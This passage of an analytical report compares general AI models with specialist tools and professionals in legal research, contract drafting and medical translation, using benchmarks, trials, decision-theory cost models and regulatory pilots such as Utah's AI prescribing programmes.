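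Later general models invent far fewer cases, though the improvement has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models that had each been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations against court records. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or misnamed the case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

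Those rates are per citation, and one invented case can discredit a whole filing. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one invented case at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher rate. As with the translated discharge instructions, the true chances would be somewhat lower if errors cluster. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. An obscure case may suit the client's facts better, but it is harder to check.

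Liu and colleagues' count leaves out real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. These are more dangerous to a reader who only checks that the case exists. The researchers also tested whether AI could catch both kinds of error in 1,300 excerpts. Most came from genuine briefs into which the researchers had inserted mistakes. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the bad citations, but only 52.8% of those that pointed to the wrong page. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would still have to look up most of the citations it flagged, and would sometimes need a subscription to see them.

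### What the database of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented citations or other false content. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. The quarterly figures are falling, but 2026 still accounts for about 60% of the total.

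Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database doesn't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. If there were 100,000 in the third quarter, 376 would be 0.38% of them, and if there were a million, 0.04%. The database also includes only errors that somebody caught and a court mentioned in a decision. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to search.

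A decline in recorded cases could also mean that errors are getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of the law. A clerk can discover an invented case in a minute by searching for it, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was misstated.

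Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves. Many of these people could not get a lawyer, so the model did not replace a specialist. Their cases show that general models can do harm, but they are poor evidence that replacing lawyers lowers quality. Some errors also come from specialist products. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) lists AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis among those that users had relied on. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

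The database can show that these errors happen, that they continue with newer tools and that lawyers make them too. It provides almost no evidence about errors in contracts. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to check every citation, and the judge may check them as well. But both sides of a contract usually want it signed, and no judge reads it unless there is a dispute.

### General models, legal products and lawyers on research questions

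*VLAIR*, published by the evaluation company Vals AI in October 2025, compared ChatGPT with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and with practising lawyers. Vals AI collected 200 questions about United States law from large law firms. The lawyers could use any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

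The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored 6 points higher on sources. This adds only 2.4 points to the overall score, but it may matter more to a lawyer who has to cite those sources in court. ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products in one category, questions that needed the most recent information. It searched the open web, whereas legal products often search only their own databases.

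The lawyers were still ahead on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources. They may have lost marks elsewhere for brevity, since graders worked from lists of what a full answer should contain. But the AI products beat them on 150 of the 200 questions, so brevity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The test was easier than legal practice in two ways. Each question stated which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the main sources of error. Only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and average scores fell by 14 points on those, though ChatGPT's did not fall. The test also often gave ChatGPT partial marks when it said it could not find a particular judgment and then answered from memory, which would be risky in legal practice.

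The choice of competitors limits the result further. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that the three biggest legal research platforms did not take part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so a company that expected a poor result could keep it from being published. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer. ChatGPT matched three smaller legal products, but the comparison can't show how it would have done against the platforms that most large firms use.

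Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a harder test from August 2026, lets models search case law and the web for up to three hours per question. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and an LLM judge checked each answer against the list. Claude Opus 5 earned 90.6% of the available marks, but only 55.3% of its answers contained every required point. The gap arises mostly because small chances of missing each point add up over a whole answer. If a model got each of nine points right 90.6% of the time, independently, it would get all nine in only 41% of its answers.

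One sample question shows how leaving a single point out of a summary can be costly. A haulage company in Virginia leases two refrigerated trailers for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honouring its warranty. The company has stopped paying, but under the lease its payments to the finance company are "absolute and unconditional". Virginia law makes that promise binding once the company has accepted the trailers, so it still owes about $240,000 for the remaining 54 months. A summary that covered the price, the term and the warranty but left out this clause could look complete to the person signing the lease.

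Scores also varied widely between areas of law. This table gives the share of answers that contained every required point:

| Area of law | Questions | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 77% | 67% | 80% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 65% | 58% | 61% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 63% | 51% | 53% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 63% | 44% | 41% |
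| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 45% | 50% | 34% |
| Criminal | 57 | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| Immigration | 11 | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| Family | 22 | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall score (49.5% and 48.1%), but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on family law, by five questions out of 22. A family law practice that chose between them on the overall score would have missed this gap. With so few questions, the gap could be partly luck, but family law also had the lowest average across all the models tested. Family law is common work that affects ordinary people's children and homes, so models can be weak in an area where they would often be used.

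Models did almost as well on questions about whether a rule still applied or how it had changed as they did overall, with 27.3% of answers complete compared with 28.4%. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree, were harder for every model, and 20.7% of those answers were complete. A model can find a new statute by searching, but searching won't settle which of two conflicting courts to follow. The benchmark didn't test lawyers or legal products, so it can't show whether a specialist would do better where the models are weak.

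### Contract drafting

The independent evidence on drafting is older and more limited. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a comparison in which the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks from practising attorneys to six general AI tools, seven legal products and in-house lawyers averaging ten years' experience. The group used experts and automated scoring to assess whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate.

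The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%, a difference of one draft in 30. The general tools were slightly more reliable than the legal products but scored slightly lower for usefulness. The legal products' clearest advantage was convenience, since two-thirds of them worked inside Microsoft Word.

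The order changed on high-risk tasks, where 83% of drafts from legal products included a warning about the risk, compared with 55% from general tools and none from the lawyers. In one task, AI tools but not the lawyers flagged that a penalty clause might be unenforceable in New York, where courts can reject a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss. The lawyers may have seen their job as writing the clause they were asked for, and might have raised the risk in conversation with a real client. Even so, this is direct evidence that a specialist can miss an enforceability problem that a general model catches. The warning rates are also evidence that replacing a legal product with a general chatbot could mean fewer warnings, even though the chatbot's drafts were as reliable on average.

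The lawyers did better when a task depended on the client's commercial aims or on several documents. One task required combining a template, a list of agreed terms, some emails and a screenshot. Only a human lawyer copied the company's details completely and correctly. Errors in these details matter because a contract that names the wrong company can be hard to enforce against the right one. Newer models read images better, so they may no longer have this weakness. Humans also made simple slips, such as writing 9% instead of 10% in a clause.

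Lawyers had also done better than the AI tools at redlining (marking proposed changes on the other side's draft) in the first Vals report of February 2025. They scored 79.7%, higher than any AI tool, according to Xira, a legal services website. They also scored 70.1% on research in company filings, compared with 55.2% for the one AI product that tried it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The AI tools were all specialist products, and they are now nearly two years old.

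More recent tests mostly come from companies that sell legal AI. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* reports that the company's product beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every category. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) compared 11 systems on 21 contract guidelines and ranked LegalOn first. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters test in which experienced attorneys reviewed the work of the company's own product on 50 complex tasks. Even if the tests are honest, each company chose tasks that its own product was built to do. LegalOn says its product runs on the same kind of general models it competes against. If its result is right, the benefit comes from splitting a contract into separate provisions and checking each against a written standard, which a law firm could also ask a general model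 to do.

Harvey, another legal AI company, published less favorable results in May 2026. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports that leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of the benchmark's 1,200 or so tasks. The benchmark has about 75,000 grading criteria, or more than 60 per task, so a model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently, would complete only about 8% of the tasks. Human lawyers might not complete many either. The result shows that somebody must still check long documents drafted by models before using them, but not whether a lawyer's draft would need less correction.

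### Trials with law students

Several randomised trials have measured how AI affects people's legal work, whereas benchmarks compare a model working alone with a lawyer working alone. The first trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently but consistently made work faster. The 60 law students in the trial drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo, and saved 12% to 32% of their time, depending on the task (Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*).

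Later tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal product called Vincent AI, or without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that among 127 students, both tools improved quality in four of six assignments and productivity in five, with significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and the AI companies provided free access.

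The general model deepened students' analysis, while students using Vincent AI included no more invented law than students without AI. Vincent AI was built on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024). The trial therefore compared a legal product built on one general model with a different, more deliberate general model, so it can't show how much of either tool's advantage came from the legal features. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which current products can do.

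A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota tested whether AI improves lawyers' work or erodes their reasoning skills. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 students summarised legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised their memos. Using AI for the first step improved students' work by 50% to 70%, and the students who had used it also did better on the second step, when nobody could use AI. Everyone then used AI to revise, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

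The drop in strong drafts' scores after AI revision could mean that the AI replaced good analysis with something more ordinary. But some of the change would have happened anyway. A draft that scores very high has often benefited from luck, so its next version tends to score lower, and the reverse is true of a very weak draft. Everyone used AI in the last step, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was. The finding doesn't prove that AI harms strong work, but it gives experienced lawyers a reason to compare the AI's revision with their own version before accepting it.

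The form of help can matter too. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found in *Building a Better Lawyer* that AI-generated highlighting cut the time needed to review legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI-generated summaries made no difference. Highlighting keeps the whole text in front of the reader, who can still find a clause that the software overlooked.

All these trials kept a person in charge of the work, and the three that tested chatbots used students. They support giving AI to junior lawyers, but they don't test what happens when a client sends a model's draft straight to the other side. None followed a contract until somebody relied on it, so they can't measure the errors that take longest to appear.

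### A small specialist that won

The clearest reported win for a specialist model in legal work is in sorting regulatory documents into categories. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a white paper from the University of Cambridge's business school, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared a small model called RegGenome with general models. On documents about money laundering, RegGenome beat the best commercial general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, which implies scores of about 58% and 42%. On documents about cryptocurrency, a newer area of regulation, it led by 21 points, which implies scores of about 50% and 29%.

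The specialist also cost one-eightieth as much to run. The general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as the specialist did, which matters to a bank that has to explain its decisions to an auditor. For a company that sorts hundreds of thousands of pages by a fixed scheme, the case for the small specialist is strong even if a newer general model is now closer to it in accuracy.

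The project that built RegGenome ran the comparison, so it benefits if banks and regulators conclude that they need such a model. It also trained the model on the same kind of structured regulatory data used in the test. Part of the model's lead probably comes from having learned how labels are used in a particular scheme. A general model given several hundred labelled examples might do better than one given only the category names.

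The specialist's advantage also shrank on schemes it was not trained on. A version trained on several schemes scored 0.38 out of 1 on new ones, which is low but a useful gain over the 0.31 scored by an open general model without the training. Even on familiar material, the specialist was right only 58% of the time, so a person needs to check its work. The white paper recommends such checks and estimates that using the specialist cut reviewers' time by about 40% compared with labelling everything by hand.

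### Which legal work has lost depth

For research questions with a stated jurisdiction, premise 1 is mostly false. In 2025, a general model matched three legal products on accuracy and beat lawyers working without AI, and general models have improved since then. The legal products gave better sources, so a litigator who replaced one with a chatbot could still be worse off. No recent independent comparison has tested the biggest legal platforms. On routine contract drafts, the best general models did at least as well as experienced in-house lawyers and were better at spotting some risks.

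A general model is more likely to lack depth when the work requires choosing between conflicting authorities, combining several documents or understanding what a client wants from a deal. Lawyers had an advantage in such work in 2025, and current models still do worst when authorities conflict. If the Cambridge result holds outside the project that produced it, a general model also does worse than a small specialist model at sorting documents by a scheme the general model hasn't learned.

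Nobody has yet shown whether general models write contracts that hold up as well as a local lawyer's when a deal fails. A company could partly answer this before any dispute arises by asking a lawyer in each state where it does business to review a sample of its contracts for clauses that a court there would not enforce. The review should also cover contracts written by its previous lawyers, since the drafting study found that experienced lawyers miss such problems too.

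## Weighing uneven competence in a deployment decision

Premise 5 is that the loss in the weak domain outweighs the gains elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the error rates, how often each kind of case comes up, and how much harm an error does. Decision theory offers a simple way to combine all three.

### The rule of lowest expected loss

For each way of doing the work, multiply every domain's share of the cases by the error rate there and by the cost of one error. Then add up the results:

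expected loss = Σ (share of cases × error rate × cost of an error)

The rule is to choose the option with the lowest total. In the invented office, the specialist makes 679 common and 36 rare errors in a year's 10,000 cases, while the general model makes 388 and 120. If a common error costs 1 and a rare error costs w (the error weight), the year's losses are:

- specialist: 679 + 36w
- general model: 388 + 120w

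These are equal when w = 291/84, or about 3.5. Premise 5 is false below that weight and true above it. The office therefore only needs to know whether w is above or below 3.5. If the common errors are clumsy sentences and the rare ones are wrong drug doses, w is clearly above 3.5.

High stakes favour the specialist when they are concentrated in the cases that it handles better. If every error becomes more harmful by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the comparison, as it did in Wasi's formula. Hasan and colleagues suggest specialised systems for high-stakes work in one domain and general models for broad, low-risk tasks, but high stakes alone don't favour the specialist.

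The break-even weight also depends heavily on the case mix. If rare cases made up 1.5% of the work instead of 3%, the weight would be about 7. At 10%, it would be just under 1, so the specialist would be the better choice even if a rare error did no more harm than a common one. Two offices with different case mixes could therefore measure the same accuracies for the same model and rightly make opposite decisions.

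The general model got 9 of 15 rare cases right in the test, so its true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Across that range, the break-even weight runs from about 1.9 to 12, so an office that set its error weight at 5 could not decide from this test.

### Keeping a specialist for some of the cases

The office could also use the general model and keep a specialist for deferral. Suppose the model passes on 80% of the rare cases and, unnecessarily, 5% of the common ones. The specialist then handles 240 rare and 485 common cases, and the errors are:

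- common: 9,215 × 4% + 485 × 7% ≈ 403
- rare: 60 × 40% + 240 × 12% ≈ 53

Deferral beats the general model alone if a rare error counts as more than about 0.2 common errors. It also beats the specialist alone until a rare error counts as more than about 16 common errors. Above that weight, the 17 extra rare errors that deferral makes outweigh the 276 common errors it avoids.

These figures leave out running costs. To include them, the office has to express everything in the same unit, such as money. Suppose a common error costs $500, the general model costs $1 a case and the specialist $40 a case:

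| | Running cost | Common errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $400,000 | $339,500 | $18,000 × w |
| General model | $10,000 | $194,000 | $60,000 × w |
| General model with deferral | $39,000 | $201,300 | $26,400 × w |

The specialist now beats the general model only when w exceeds about 13, and beats deferral only when w exceeds about 59. Deferral beats using the general model alone once w exceeds 1.1. But combining the two kinds of cost into one total doesn't show who bears each. The office keeps the $390,000 it saves by dropping the specialist, while its clients may bear most of the cost of the errors.

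The table also assumes that the office can pay a specialist by the case. If the office had to keep specialists on salary at a fixed $120,000 a year, deferral would beat the general model alone only at weights above about 3.8. The general model may cost more than $1 a case. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple chat window shifts complexity to infrastructure, compliance and specialised staff, all of which cost money. The table also leaves out the value of still having a specialist if the model turns out worse than expected.

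### From the reject option to model routing

Researchers studied when a system should decline to answer long before language models existed. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the reject option for pattern-recognition systems. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. With a refusal penalty of 0.1, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

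Chow's rule does not depend on who handles the case next. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced the fixed penalty for refusing a case with the expert's chance of error. If all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the model is 70% sure of an answer and the expert would be right 60% of the time. Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 0.1 would pass the case on, while Mozannar and Sontag's rule would keep it with the model.

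Asking an expert usually costs something. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by setting the cost of deferral to a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge. Under this rule, the office should defer to the specialist when the model's chance of error exceeds the specialist's by more than the charge divided by the cost of an error. If the charge is $40 and an error on a common case costs $500, the margin is 8 percentage points. The specialist is wrong 7% of the time, so the office should defer on common cases where the model's chance of error is above 15%. The same charge matters less when errors cost more, and the margin is only 0.4 points for a rare case where an error costs $10,000.

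Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train a model first and add deferral later. In their example, cases fall into two groups, and the expert gets the larger group right every time. The model can only classify cases by drawing a straight line between them. If it is trained alone, one line has to serve both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one. A model with limited capacity can therefore focus on a narrow set of cases when a specialist covers the rest.

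The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and trains the model on records that contain both the right answer and the expert's decision. Such records are scarcest in tail domains. An organisation that buys access to a general model usually can't retrain it, so it has to add deferral outside the model.

Model routing does this between AI models, using software called a router to choose which model should handle each query. In a related design called a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a scoring program decides whether to pass the query to a more expensive one. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou described a cascade called FrugalGPT in 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Research has since moved towards more complicated choices. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional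 Advice* (2026) cites work on choosing among several experts, controlling how much work each receives and dividing questions among language models.

A router can cut costs substantially without maintaining quality in rarely used domains. If its developer trains it to maximize average quality at a given price, rare cases count for as little in training as they do in an average score. OpenAI said it trained its router partly on when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Those signals help identify obviously bad answers, but a patient who can't tell that a translation is wrong won't switch models because of it.

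### When the model does not recognise a rare case

Deferral works only if some signal separates the cases the model will get wrong from the rest. If the office's general model assigned 95% confidence to every case, it would never defer one under Chow's rule with a 90% threshold.

The next table keeps the share of common cases passed on at 5% and varies the share of rare ones. Running costs are again left out:

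| Share of rare cases passed on | Rare errors | Weight above which the specialist alone is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 78 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 103 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 116 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the model defers rare cases no more often than common ones, and the break-even weight is 3.5, the same as with no deferral.

Even a high deferral rate can be misleading. The 80% figure is based on the assumption that the model is equally likely to defer rare cases it would get right and those it would get wrong. Suppose instead that it defers 168 of the 180 it would get right but only 72 of the 120 it would get wrong, because it is confident about many of its mistakes. It still defers 240 cases, or 80%, but errors on rare cases rise from 53 to 77 and the break-even weight falls to about 7. An office that checks deferral should therefore examine the cases the model kept as well as those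 it deferred.

In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions or escalates the request to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one physician accepted 97% of the renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious.

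The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement between physicians doesn't prove that a renewal was safe. The state has started an independent review. But the figures show a practical difficulty with deferral. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless escalations but could also let through some requests that should have reached a physician. Lowering the 5% in the office example without also lowering the 80% requires a better signal, not just a different threshold.

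Fixed rules can help because they don't depend on the model's confidence. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state's pilot excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A hospital could similarly send every document in Haitian Creole to a translator, since the patient's record normally states the language. Such rules work well for domains that somebody has thought to name, but they don't catch a rare kind of case that looks ordinary to everyone involved.

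### Total benefit, minimum standards and priority

The rule of lowest expected loss counts every error by its cost, whoever suffers it. Some people reject this even when they accept all the numbers. With an error weight of 5 and no running costs, the office's three options look like this:

| | Total loss | Accuracy in common cases | Accuracy in rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 859 | 93.0% | 88.0% |
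| General model | 988 | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| General model with deferral | 667 | 95.9% | 82.4% |

Minimising total loss favours deferral. The best argument for this principle comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in the 1950s asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. A client who didn't know whether their own case would be common or rare would want the smallest expected loss. Any other choice accepts more harm overall, and harm to people with common cases is no less real. The main objection is that enough small conveniences can outweigh a serious injury. Raising the error weight makes this less likely, but at any finite weight, a large enough number of minor benefits will still outweigh the injury.

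Another principle requires a minimum standard in every domain. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and professional licensing follows a similar idea. A minimum standard suits credence goods because clients who can't judge quality need assurance that it won't fall below a certain level. But the result depends on how high the minimum is. A minimum of 80% rules out only the general model used alone, while a minimum of 85% leaves only the specialist. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a domain, since any system will fail somewhere if the domains are small enough.

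A third view, which Derek Parfit named the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Speakers of small languages and people with rare diseases often have worse services already, so a further loss to them may matter more. An extreme version considers only the worst-served group, which would favour the specialist here. A milder version multiplies the harm weight of 5 by a priority factor. With a factor of 2, deferral still has the lowest loss, and the specialist has a lower loss than deferral only when the factor exceeds about 3.3.

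Priority should depend on how badly off a person is, though, and people in a tail domain differ in this. A shipping magnate with an unusual insurance contract is poorly served by a model that knows little about marine insurance, but isn't badly off. An organisation that uses the priority view should keep the priority factor separate from the error weight, so that others can see which part of its decision rests on measured harm and which on its view of fairness.

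Deferral does well under the total and a moderate minimum, and under priority unless the priority factor is large. People who disagree about fairness can therefore often agree to defer. They will disagree about the remaining choice when no affordable deferral works, or when some people who need help have no specialist available.

### When the alternative is no specialist

Comparing a general model with a specialist overstates what many people stand to lose, because they now have no access to a specialist. Suppose the office can pay specialists to handle only 6,000 of its 10,000 cases and turns away the other 4,000, with the same mix of common and rare cases in each group. The specialists make about 407 errors on common cases and 22 on rare ones, while 3,880 people with common cases and 120 with rare ones get no help.

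If getting no help is as bad as getting a wrong answer, the specialists' option leads to 4,287 common and 142 rare failures. The general model has fewer of both, 388 and 120, so it is better at any error weight. If going without help does half as much harm as a wrong answer, the general model is better until the error weight passes about 51. If it does a tenth as much, the break-even weight is 4.7. The strength of the access argument therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For example, someone who trusts a wrong dose may be poisoned, while someone who misses an appointment because nobody translated a letter may need only a new appointment.

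The office could do better still by giving its scarce specialists all the rare cases and leaving the common ones to the general model. If it could sort the cases correctly, it would make 388 errors on common cases and 36 on rare ones, and turn nobody away. The need for access is then a reason to use both the model and the specialists, who do the most good on rare cases.

Companies that sell AI services often argue that they improve access. Nolla Health, which launched an AI system in Utah in October 2026 to prescribe acne treatments, says about a third of Americans live in what it calls a health-care desert. Its app costs a discounted $4.99 a month. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medication, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.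 Both companies benefit if regulators accept these arguments, but a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is still at risk.

A service rarely reaches only people who have no alternative. Any adult in Utah can use Nolla's app, including somebody with a dermatologist nearby. For that person the app replaces a specialist, so it should be compared with the dermatologist. A fair evaluation would ask users what they would have done without the app and count the two groups separately. Otherwise, a hospital could cite the needs of patients without interpreters to justify dismissing the interpreters that other patients have.

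The argument also tends to be weakest where the need is greatest. Specialists are hard to find in languages such as Maasai, but the machine translations of Maasai in the 2025 competition were largely unusable. But a strong general model may greatly help a rural patient who has a common condition and speaks a common language. If that patient can't reach a specialist, a minimum standard that blocks the model for falling short of one would make the patient worse off without helping anyone else.

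### What the existing rules require

In the United States, health providers that receive federal funds must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This wording was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation.

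The law firm Sheppard Mullin's overview *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026) notes that many health documents will meet at least one of these conditions. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the rule in 2024, it rejected a proposal to require review of every machine translation. In December 2024, HHS added that in an emergency, a provider may hand over the translation first and have a translator review it as soon as practicable. Patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors.

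The law around the rule is changing. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact (unequal effects without intent to discriminate) to establish discrimination under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The change doesn't itself remove the requirement for human review, but it could make it harder to challenge a hospital whose translations are worse in some languages. A hospital should check the current status of both rules before relying on either.

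In terms of the expected-loss rule, the translation requirement takes into account the harm an error in a document could do, but not how accurate the system is. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS justified the requirement partly by citing error rates that were ["unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings"]. That reason has become weaker for Spanish as models have improved, but it remains strong for languages they write badly. Because the requirement is the same for both, it protects patients even when nobody has discovered that a model is weak in their language, though some reviews will find nothing wrong.

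Utah's approach lets supervision loosen as evidence accumulates. Nolla's system is a narrow product that uses face scans and a questionnaire to choose among approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to the next 500, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review only a sample.

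Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each early prescription, followed by daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes the company as promising two independent physicians at first, reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

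These conditions are sensible, but they can't rule out a weak domain. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%. The agreement target is an average. Suppose 3% of users have another skin disease that resembles acne, and the system treats all of them for acne. If physicians agreed with all the remaining prescriptions, agreement would be 97% and the system would pass.

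The earlier Doctronic pilot handles this better. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm's summary, reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. A rarely prescribed class takes longer to reach 250, so it stays under supervision for longer. Afterwards, physicians check about 10% of prescriptions at random, so common classes get more checks. In a class with 40 renewals a year, they would check about four.

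A staged rollout also depends on who designs and monitors it. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the Doctronic pilot, objecting that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept the pilot running and replied that it receives detailed monthly reports and can change or cancel the programme if it misses its safety benchmarks. Under Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, and the agreement does not override federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval, or whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

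Lawyers are personally responsible for the work they do with AI. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to verify the output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure goes further in federal court, where whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Showing that the model is usually right doesn't satisfy that duty.

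These duties give little protection to a company that asks a chatbot for a contract without involving a lawyer, because nobody bound by them has signed anything. Even when a professional does sign, they may not know enough to review the work. A lawyer who has never handled an immigration case can confirm that each cited decision exists without noticing that the most important one is missing.

### A hospital chooses a translation system

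A hypothetical hospital discharges 5,000 patients a year who need written instructions in another language, 4,700 in Spanish and 300 in Haitian Creole. Its translators often can't finish before the patient leaves. The hospital is considering a general model, either alone or with a qualified translator reviewing each sheet.

The hospital counts only errors that could injure a patient. It estimates that 10% of patients who go home with an English sheet will misunderstand something dangerous. Its other estimates are:

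| | Spanish: dangerous errors | Spanish: late | Haitian Creole: dangerous errors | Haitian Creole: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1% | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| Model alone | 1% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Model with reviewer | 0.3% | 5% | 3% | 30% |

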